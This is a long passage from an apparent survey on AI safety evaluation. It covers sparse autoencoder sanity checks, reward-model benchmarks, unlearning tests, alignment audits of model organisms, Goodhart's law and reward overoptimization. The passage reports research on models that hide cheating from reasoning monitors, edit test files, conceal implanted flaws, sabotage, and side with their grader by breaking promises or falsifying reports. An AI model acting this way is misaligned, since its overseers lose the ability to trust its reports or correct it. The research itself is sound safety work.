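Another way to check a score is to apply it to something that should fail. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to automated interpretability scores. For these scores, a language model reads texts that activate a latent and describes the latent. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active, and more accurate predictions earn a higher score.

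Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Although the random copies had learned nothing about language, in many settings their latents had interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models, especially in the larger models. The score was close to chance only in a separate control that kept the trained model but gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared.

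A likely explanation is that a random network still responds to the same word in a consistent way. A latent that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as expected if the latents became more abstract, but not in the random copies. The interpretability score had not detected this difference.

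In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact. They fixed some of the autoencoder's weights at random starting values, or let them change only slightly from those values, and trained the rest.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
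| Editing facts in the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The fully trained autoencoders did slightly better on three of the four tests, so the scores were mostly in the expected order. But if replacing a core part with random numbers lowers the scores so little, a gain of one or two points from a new design is weak evidence that it has found better concepts. The comparison is limited because the partly random versions could still learn a good deal with their remaining weights.

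Korznikov and colleagues also ran an experiment with 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. All four designs they tested explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. But one design recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7–9%, so the reconstruction scores did not show how well each design recovered the features, which is what the researchers wanted to know.

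### A practical test against a simple rival

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' requests, a task that matters for safety. They compared autoencoders with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the raw activations. They trained both methods on one set of requests and tested them on others, including some disguised with new *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

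The researchers expected autoencoders to have an advantage on the new requests, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. But the linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new requests. A classifier with a single latent could not fit the training data, and one with about 20 latents did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe that saw only the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on the new requests, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

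The autoencoder latents did help the team find a flaw in its data. Harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a classifier could have exploited this. Fixing the flaw helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could detect such problems about as well.

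Smith and colleagues gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority after these results and similar ones from other groups, though they still recommend autoencoders for exploring unexplained behaviour. Years of reconstruction scores could not have revealed the problem, because those scores only compare autoencoders with one another, and a ranking of autoencoders can be correct even if all of them are worse than a much simpler method.

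The practical comparisons also led to a better score. SAEBench now includes a version of sparse probing that is based on work by Kantamneni and colleagues and uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin found this version the most reliable of the tests he examined, although it still distinguished poorly between close variants of one design.

### Reward models

Developers often train language models on human preferences. They cannot ask a person to judge each of the millions of answers a model produces in training, so they first train a *reward model* to predict which answers people would prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

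e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

If the scores are 2 and 1, the chance is 73%. Developers can use a reward model to pick the best of several finished answers (*best-of-N sampling*) or to train another model to produce answers that score highly.

Training a language model with every candidate reward model would be expensive, so developers compare reward models on benchmarks. *RewardBench* (2024) provides prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model's score is the share of prompts for which it rates the better answer higher.

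Later in 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that among the top reward models, RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the quality of the language models trained with them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer who picked the highest-scoring reward model from that group would have tended to get a worse language model. The negative correlation applied only to the top of the ranking, so the benchmark may still have separated good reward models from bad ones.

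*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark, in which most tasks require picking the one right answer out of four, and tested how well it predicts the results of both uses. For best-of-N sampling, 113 reward models chose among 16 answers to each question, on mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. By the arcsine formula, the benchmark would put about 84% of random pairs of reward models in the right order.

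The benchmark was much less good at predicting training results. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model, which began with an average score of 54.1 on a set of general tests. Benchmark scores roughly identified the worst reward models. But reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models of similar quality, scoring around 60 on the general tests, as long as the reward model suited the language model being trained.

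Some reward models with top benchmark scores hardly improved the language model. They had usually been built from a different language model than the one they were used to train, or had been trained on a different set of prompts. Other benchmarks had the same weakness. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the reward model itself.

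The difference between the two uses makes sense because in best-of-N sampling, a reward model chooses among finished answers, which is almost exactly what the benchmark tests. In training, the language model keeps changing in response to the scores and may start to produce answers unlike any in the benchmark. The correlation of 0.87 is good evidence for using the benchmark with best-of-N sampling, but it is weaker evidence about safety because the tests of the chosen answers measured general skills, not harm.

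### Unlearning

Researchers use *unlearning* to try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful, while leaving its other knowledge intact. They usually score a method with two sets of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy should fall on questions about the dangerous subject and stay the same on other subjects.

SAEBench uses this approach in one of its eight tests. The researchers find latents that are active more often on biology texts than on general ones, and set them to negative values whenever they activate. They then check whether the model does worse on a set of biology questions related to weapons. The intervention can lower the score considerably, but it does not change the model's weights, so anyone who could run the model without it would have the original model.

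Methods that do change the weights can have a similar problem. Many of them teach a model to answer badly on a subject without erasing what it knows. Researchers have repeatedly recovered much of the supposedly lost knowledge, often with brief further training, sometimes on unrelated text. Carefully worded prompts have also recovered some of it.

The question test can then rank two methods in the wrong order. Suppose a model answers 65% of dangerous questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Method A lowers this to 26% and method B only to 35%, so A looks better. After an hour of further training, the model treated with A is back at 60%, while the one treated with B is at 40%. B is the safer method for a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. For a model that people can use only through a company's website, A might still be the better choice, since ordinary users can't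 retrain it.

Evaluators have since proposed attacking a model before testing it. They can retrain the model on some facts from the removed subject and test it on others. If it answers questions that the retraining did not cover, the knowledge was probably still there. They can also compare how fast it relearns the subject with how fast a model learns it from scratch, or look for traces of the knowledge in the model's activations.

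These tests are a clear improvement because they measure resistance to something an attacker might do, but their results depend on how hard the tester tries. A method that survives an hour of retraining may fail after a day, so comparisons between methods should use the same attacks and the same amount of computing.

### Auditing tools

An *alignment audit* is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody knows whether the model is sound or the auditor missed something. Researchers solve this problem by auditing model organisms, which are models with implanted flaws, because they know what the auditor should find.

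Until recently, researchers had only a handful of suitable models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them, covering 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They implanted each behaviour in some models with sample conversations that showed it, and in others with invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

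The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran the audit 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues had also tested each tool without the agent to guide its development. In one of these tests, an AI judge that knew the hidden behaviour checked whether the tool's output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on their own but did not help the agent, a mismatch they call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

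| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| One of three prompting tools, which the agent operated itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three tools, with a second AI model writing many varied inputs | 51.6–58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking misbehaviour | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three prompting tools let the agent make the model continue a raw text, write the user's next message, or start its reply with words the agent has chosen. The tools gave the agent no overall advantage when it operated them itself, but they raised its success rate by about 17 to 23 percentage points when a second model wrote the inputs. That increase is one measure of how much of the tools' value the agent had failed to use. The agent never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

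Steering towards honesty, which shifts a model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers, made the agent 13 points worse. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions. It could not ignore them as a judge that already knows the right answer can. The judge-based test therefore did not measure how often a tool misleads someone who doesn't know the answer, even though this affects how useful the tool is.

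The agent also drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. One model became more and more cheerful as a conversation went on. The Petri transcripts described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

Sparse autoencoders were of little use overall, although they helped in some cases. On one version of a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in eight with an autoencoder that pointed to concepts such as AI governance. It succeeded in 15 with each of two prompting tools whose inputs were written by a second model.

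Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing tools in isolation may be misleading about how useful the tools are. An agent's success rate with the tools is a better measure, but it reflects the abilities of one agent, in this case Haiku 4.5. The researchers expect that the gap between the two measures may narrow as agents improve. More capable agents might make better use of tools that Haiku 4.5 ignored or misunderstood.

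### When a more realistic test helped

| Tool | Cheap score | How well it kept the order | What a more realistic test added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Reconstruction at a given sparsity | Identified the weakest design, but not the most useful one | Showed that a simpler method did better, but could not separate close variants |
| Reward models | Share of better answers chosen | Well for best-of-N, poorly for training beyond the worst models | Showed that the best choice depends on the model being trained |
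| Unlearning | Accuracy on dangerous questions | Unreliable when methods hide knowledge | Exposed hidden knowledge, within the limits of the attacks tried |
| Auditing tools | Evidence in the tool's output | Often failed to predict what helped the agent | Revealed tools that the agent ignored or that misled it |

The easily obtained scores worked best when real use was nearly the same task as the test, as in best-of-N sampling, or when the options differed greatly. They failed when real use added something the test left out, such as further training or an agent who doesn't know the answer.

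More realistic tests corrected some of these failures, but they took more resources and applied to fewer situations. For example, a result from training one language model may not hold for another. These tests were often most useful because they included a comparison with not using the tool at all. Researchers could learn that autoencoders were the worse choice for detecting harmful intent only by comparing them with a linear probe, and that honesty steering did more harm than good only by comparing it with ordinary chat.

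### Whether model organisms resemble flawed models

Implanted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models received brief, narrow training in a single behaviour. Earlier research found that such training leaves clear traces in a small part of a model's activations. A flaw that developed gradually over months of ordinary training could be more diffuse.

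This matters for a ranking because natural flaws may reduce some tools' success more than others'. The order of the tools in AuditBench already depends on how the researchers made the models. In one group of models that had learned their behaviours from documents, 86.6% of audits succeeded when they used text continuation with a second model writing the inputs. This is expected, since the tool makes a model produce more text like the documents it learned from. Tools that read or change a model's activations raised the average success rate in the same group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by three to four percentage points in models with stronger training against confessing.

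In the hardest group of models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, nine of 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat. The best tool beat chat by only 2.1 points, or about five of its 224 runs in this group, which could easily be chance. If real flaws resemble this group more than the others, AuditBench gives almost no guidance on which tool to use. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of models, because nobody knows which kind is closest to a future model with a real flaw.

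*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, an essay that proposes judging auditing tools by an agent's success rate, warns of a "huge risk" that researchers will develop techniques that work only on model organisms. It suggests also using models whose flaws came to light after release, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o. These models provide a more realistic test of whether an auditor would have caught a flaw before release. However, few such models exist, and they cover only flaws that someone has already found. An agent may also have read about a famous case in its training data.

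Implanted flaws are sometimes a better guide than the natural flaws in current models. Researchers worry most about future models that recognise an audit and hide their aims, and an implanted flaw can imitate that behaviour better than a natural flaw like flattery, which shows up in ordinary conversation.

Auditors must also avoid accusing harmless models. AuditBench cannot test this because every model in it has a hidden behaviour, and nine wrong guesses do not lower the agent's score if the tenth is right. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This was an easy case, since the saboteurs had no training in concealment. Two harmless models are also too few to establish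 a low rate of false alarms, because an auditor who wrongly accused half of all harmless models would still clear both of them a quarter of the time.

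## What happens when a score is optimised

Researchers check a safety score on options that already exist, such as 30 published models or a dozen training methods. They then use the score to produce new options by keeping whatever scores best or by training a model until it scores well. If one of the original options scored well without being safe, it made the overall ranking only slightly less accurate, but optimisation can make such options the usual result.

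Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that long-standing statistical relationships tended to break down once the authorities relied on them to control the economy. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Four mechanisms

Several mechanisms can produce this result. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four.

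*Regressional Goodhart* happens because a top score is partly luck. This is the effect calculated earlier for the best of 20 safeguards, where the expected gain shrank by a factor of r but stayed positive.

*Extremal Goodhart* happens when optimisation pushes the score beyond the range in which people checked it. Among ordinary chatbots, those that refuse more requests about self-harm may do less damage. But a chatbot that refuses all of them would also turn away a user who asks how to help a suicidal friend.

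*Causal Goodhart* happens when the score is correlated with the property but does not cause it. Suppose that attacks are less common among models that mention possible victims in their written reasoning. If a developer trained a model to mention victims, the model might do so and still attack.

*Adversarial Goodhart* requires another agent with its own goal. If a regulator announces which prompts it will use to judge models, a company can train its model on those prompts. Similarly, the model itself is the adversary if it detects a safety test and behaves well only during the test.

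A larger test reduces luck, so it helps mainly against the regressional form.

### A measured curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how a proxy fails as a model is optimised harder against it. Human judgments would have been too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgments and optimised language models against those proxies, which let them track the gold and proxy scores together.

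They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the optimised model gives the same answers with the same probabilities as the original, and grows as the two differ. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

d(a − b·d) for picking the best of many samples, and

d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a describes how much the proxy helps at first, and b describes how quickly the help wears off. For picking the best sample, the slope of the gold score is a − 2bd, so the score peaks at d = a/(2b). The peak value is a²/(4b), and the gain falls back to zero at d = a/b.

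For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2. Picking the best of n samples gives a divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, so each value of d corresponds to a number of samples.

| Samples to choose from | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The first 16 samples provide 90% of the possible gain. Going from 147 samples to 10,000 loses about a fifth of the possible gain, even though the proxy score keeps rising.

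For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), which is about 20 with the same illustrative constants. If b is 10% larger than expected, the peak moves to about 14, while the best-of-n peak moves only from 2.0 to 1.8. A developer who slightly misestimates the constants could therefore train far past the best point.

In the experiments, larger proxy models and proxies trained on more data remained more reliable under optimisation. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning, a common precaution, had much the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence.

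Later researchers found ways to delay the decline. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and optimised a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest. This nearly eliminated the decline for best-of-n sampling, and did the same for reinforcement learning when combined with a small divergence penalty. The method depends on the reward models making different mistakes. If they all score flattery too highly, the lowest score will also be too high. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found similar declines in methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model.

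Developers now often reward a model when its program passes a set of tests or its answer matches a known solution. A model cannot raise its score on these checks through flattery, but it may find that it can edit the test file. The true score may then fall abruptly, and a smooth curve fitted to earlier training would not predict the drop.

### When the top scores are mostly error

The harm from selecting on a score depends on how large its errors can get. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this for a score that is the sum of true value and an independent error. If the errors have heavier tails than the true values, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, a high enough score is almost entirely error. The expected true value of the selected option then falls back towards the average.

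The two columns below compare normally distributed errors with heavy-tailed ones. In both, true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a variance of 3. The heavy-tailed errors, in the last column, follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
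|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

When errors are normal, a candidate's true quality is on average a quarter of its score. When errors are heavy-tailed, most are small, so a score of 3 is better evidence of quality than in the normal case, but a score of 10 is much worse evidence. About one candidate in 900 scores above 10 with heavy-tailed errors, compared with one in 3.5 million with normal errors. A researcher who tested a proxy with heavy-tailed errors on 30 ordinary candidates could find that it worked well and then be misled by the top scorer among 10,000.

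Kwa and colleagues also showed that a penalty on KL divergence does not prevent this. Suppose the original model gives a worthless answer once in a million times, and a faulty grader awards it a million points. Raising that answer's frequency to once in a thousand adds about 1,000 points to the average reward but only 0.006 to the divergence, so by this measure the model is still almost identical to the original.

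When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, stronger optimisation keeps increasing the true value. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. That is reassuring about those models, but independence matters too. If longer answers get higher scores and are also less accurate, optimisation can lower the true value even without extreme errors. Tests and graders that a model can hack are more likely to have heavy-tailed errors, because a single loophole can turn a complete failure into a perfect score.

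### When maximising a proxy does harm

In statistical models, the gap between score and property is an error. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, starts instead from what the proxy leaves out. He builds on a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020), in which the state of the world is a list of features. True value depends on all the features, the proxy depends on only some, and improving any feature uses up some of the same limited resources.

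Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimisation converges to the state with the highest proxy score, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. If a missing feature were any higher, the optimiser could raise the score by reducing it and using the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes.

This is harmful only if the missing features matter enough. Neth rejects the condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used to establish harm. It guarantees a loss only if the missing features can fall low enough, and it excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible level. He proposes two conditions in its place:

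- *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible state keeps at least one missing feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then fails to reach the best state.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some missing feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually does more harm than doing nothing.

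One of his examples has two features, x and y, neither of which can go below zero. True value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. In a safety setting, x could be how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests, which the developer measures, and y could be its honesty, which nobody measures. True value is highest when x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximising x gives x = 4.25 and y = 0.

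Whether that is harmful depends on the starting point. A model that starts with 2 on each feature improves slightly, from a total of 4 to 4.25, while one that starts with 3 on each falls from 6 to 4.25. But if the developer first uses up the spare budget without reducing honesty, the total rises to 6.58 before it falls. It returns to 6 only when x reaches 4, so the model is still better than it was at the start if the developer stops before then.

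Actual Balance is plausible for many safety scores. For example, a score that counts only refusals of harmful requests omits help with harmless ones, and a model that never helps anyone is worse than today's models. The assumption of a limited budget is more doubtful, because refusing to explain how to build a bomb need not make a model less honest, and training sometimes improves several traits together. The theorem applies only where improving the score eventually requires worsening something the score omits.

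The result also concerns only the end of the process. Choosing the best of five training methods is far from maximising a score, though a long reinforcement learning run comes closer. Neth points out that the result does not show how soon the harm begins. He suggests optimising a proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping and looking for a better one. This requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be difficult, because the damage may appear late and other changes may cause or conceal it. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update within days because users noticed the flattery, but they would not notice in the same way that a model had become better at hiding sabotage.

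### How far a correlation can carry

In *Correlated Proxies*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan (2025) ask how far a developer can optimise a proxy before its known correlation with the true reward stops offering protection. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when the proxy correlates with the true reward over a reference model's behaviour, but optimising the proxy produces a model that does worse than the reference on the true reward.

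Let r be that correlation, and measure both gains in standard deviations of the reference model's rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × χ] / r,

where χ is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the new model's behaviour has moved. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a part that does not, and assumes that the second part did as much damage as the distance allows.

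Suppose r = 0.5 and training raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations. If χ is 2.2, close to the smallest distance at which such a gain is possible, the true gain is at least 0.19. If χ is 4, the formula allows a loss of up to 2.9. So a rise in the score is more trustworthy when training has changed the model little.

The chi-squared divergence rises much more than the KL divergence when rare behaviour becomes common. If a trick goes from appearing in one reply in 100,000 to one in ten, the KL divergence is about 0.8, but the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the chi-squared divergence, and in their experiments this prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty.

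These conditions fit the training of a single model fairly well. A reply with the same content in the same situation does the same harm whichever training method produced it, so training that only changes how often a model gives each kind of reply preserves the link between reply and harm. Medical researchers cannot rely on a correlation among patients in this way, because a drug may affect survival without changing the surrogate. However, a developer needs to know r for whole tasks, including later consequences, and must have seen the relevant behaviour in the reference model. If the new model does something the reference model never did, as often happens when it gains new capabilities, χ is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

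### Discarding bad ideas or training on the score

A developer with a good safety test can hold it back and discard models that fail, or include it in training so that more models pass. Training on the test makes a pass less informative, but it may also make more of the models safe. Bayes' rule shows how to weigh the two effects:

odds that a passing model is safe = odds before the test × (chance that a safe model passes / chance that an unsafe one passes).

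The figures below are invented.

| Use of the test | Safe before testing | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Passing models that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back | 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Trained on, with a moderate benefit | 80% | 99% | 90% | 81% |
| Trained on, with a large benefit | 95% | 99% | 90% | 95% |

Neither policy is always better. In this example, training on the test is the better policy only if it makes at least about 89% of models safe. Timing also matters, because training on a test early, before a model can recognise or fake it, may shape how the model develops, while the same training later may mainly teach a capable model to pass.

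The decision to hold the test back can also depend on cost. If safe models are rare, a developer who does so may have to discard many expensive training runs before one passes, and will be tempted to keep going until one does. But repeated failures are evidence against the whole approach. Suppose a training idea produces safe models either 60% of the time or 2% of the time, with both rates equally likely at the start, and the test works as in the first row of the table. If the first model passes, it has about an 80% chance of being safe. If nine models fail and the tenth passes, that model's chance is only about 16%, because the idea almost certainly has the 2% rate.

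A held-back test is therefore better used to reject ideas, ideally on small trial runs, than to retry one idea until a version passes. Rejecting ideas still optimises for the test score, but only weakly. Picking the best of 20 candidates creates a divergence of at most about 2, and each doubling of the number of candidates adds less than 0.7. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, and it rewards any behaviour that raises the score even slightly.

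Experiments have shown that a model trained against a safety monitor can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. With enough training, the model learned to cheat without revealing its intention in that reasoning. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Cloud (2026) studied monitors that make systematic mistakes. Neither penalising the flagged answers nor removing them from the training data stopped models from learning to cheat, because the cheating that the monitor missed still earned a reward.

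Cloud proposes a way to use the monitor without rewarding concealment. The model learns from flagged answers as usual, but those answers update only a separate set of added parameters. Deleting these parameters after training removes much or all of the cheating, and the model keeps its improvement on the intended tasks. The reinforcement learning experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The result was similar in a further test where a 32-billion-parameter model learned from the records of stronger models that had cheated.

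### Models that side with the grader

In most of these examples, the model has no concept of a score. A more capable model can form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them, a tendency called *reward-seeking*. Such a model behaves the same as a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model follows its grader by changing what the model believes. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the copies behave differently, each in the way it was taught the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

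The researchers needed the grader's preferences to conflict with users' preferences because models generalise from one authority to another. In early trials, a model that read only about the grader's preferences could conclude that users shared them, so it could have been following the grader to please users.

Researchers applied the method to four stages of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training, using harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law as training progressed. Its preferences among the other three changed much less. The shift towards the grader was clear on simple programming problems but smaller and less certain on some other tests.

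In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents described | Early stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |

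Which of the two stages is safer depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. A developer who tested both stages only when the model believed that honesty was rewarded would choose the late stage, which is far worse than the earlier one when the model believes the opposite. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report, the gap between results under the two beliefs was also much larger at the late stage.

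The 87% figure was close to the late-stage model's rate before it read any documents. The model became far more honest after reading that the grader rewards honesty, but not much more dishonest after reading that it rewards finished tasks. The results come from one training run, mostly from short coding tasks, and o3 had further safety training before release. They show what capabilities training can do to a model, but are weaker evidence about the models people use.

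Some checks support the method. Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that another laboratory had trained to cheat on coding tests. In a choice between two ways of building a list, the gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the cheating one. A second cheating model, built from Kimi K2.5, showed a smaller rise, from 2 points to 15. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

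The growth in reward-seeking has not appeared in every model tested. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor setup.

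### Why reward-seeking might spread

A behaviour does not need to be common at the start of reinforcement learning to dominate at the end. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the safety-relevant behaviours present before reinforcement learning help to predict the final ones, but their frequency can change dramatically. The report gives a rule for how much weight a behaviour gains in each batch of training, on a logarithmic scale:

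gain = k × π × A.

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, A is its average reward advantage over other attempts at the same task, and k is a constant of the training method. A behaviour that appears in 50% of attempts and has an advantage of 0.1 at first grows five times as fast as one that appears in 1% of attempts and has an advantage of 1. The rarer behaviour's growth speeds up as its π rises. A safety test early in training could therefore rank two models correctly at that point and still fail to predict which will be safer at the end.

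Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test explanations they have so far mostly argued about in words.

*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a trick works in only one environment, while working out what the grader rewards helps in all of them. With ten equally common environments, training reinforces the trick in 10% of tasks. With 1,000, the share falls to 0.1%, but reward-seeking still helps in every task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the same argument without the mathematics. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if training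 is varied enough. The variety needed follows roughly a power law, so each tenfold drop in the starting frequency of reward-seeking multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

If the hypothesis is right, developers face a problem, because varied training tasks are also the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson. A model that has learned to edit one test file will stop earning rewards for it if most tasks have no such file, but one that has learned to work out what the grader rewards may do well on all the new tasks. Training one model on a few kinds of task and a copy on many, with the same total compute, would show whether variety encourages models to focus on the grader. Researchers could then use contrastive documents to compare how strongly each model favours what its grader rewards.

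## Whether safety research should be organised around scores

When researchers organise a field around a score, they optimise for that score, though more slowly than a training run does. They drop ideas that score badly, build on those that score well, and may end up with methods that suit the test better than the problem. Some safety researchers would accept this risk because they think having no agreed measure of progress is worse. Others think a poor measure would do more damage than none.

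### The case for a shared number

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues for a shared measure in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (August 2025). He contrasts alignment with the design of neural networks, where researchers try to lower *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. People could game perplexity, but Marks observes that this rarely matters in practice, and that the field doesn't need a council of senior researchers to decide which improvements are real. Alignment researchers have no similar measure, so they might not agree on whether a cure for reward hacking would count as progress if it left flattery untouched.

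Marks proposes that an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that raise an auditing agent's success rate on a standard set of test models. For example, researchers who work on *model diffing*, which looks for differences between two versions of a model, usually check a method by seeing whether its output looks plausible. Marks would have them give the method to an agent and measure whether the agent more often discovers that a model trained on insecure code has become broadly misaligned.

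He lists four drawbacks of having no such measure. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, replied in the comments that a productive science should have all four.

| Cost, according to Marks | Ngo's reply |
|---|---|
| Newcomers don't know what to work on, so the field grows slowly | The field is confusing, so newcomers should be unsure, and fast-moving fields are always hard to enter |
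| Nobody can tell which approaches deserve more investment | This is an accurate view of the evidence, and researchers should pursue different bets |
| A few leading figures decide what matters | Science works because people can reject a consensus, including a consensus about what to measure |
| Researchers learn whether a project went well only from its reception | Experiments give constant feedback, and good researchers can judge their own work |

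Marks attached several caveats to his proposal. At the time, auditors had only one good test model for open-ended audits, so his team had to develop and evaluate its agent on the same model. The people tuning an agent also know the hidden flaw and may unintentionally steer the agent towards it. Making the test model had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work, although some of this went into a technique that later models could reuse. Test models will also have to change as AI systems do. Marks therefore claims only that an agent's success rate is the right kind of measure of progress. AuditBench, with its 56 flawed models, has since eased the shortage of test models.

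### Whether a bad measure is worse than none

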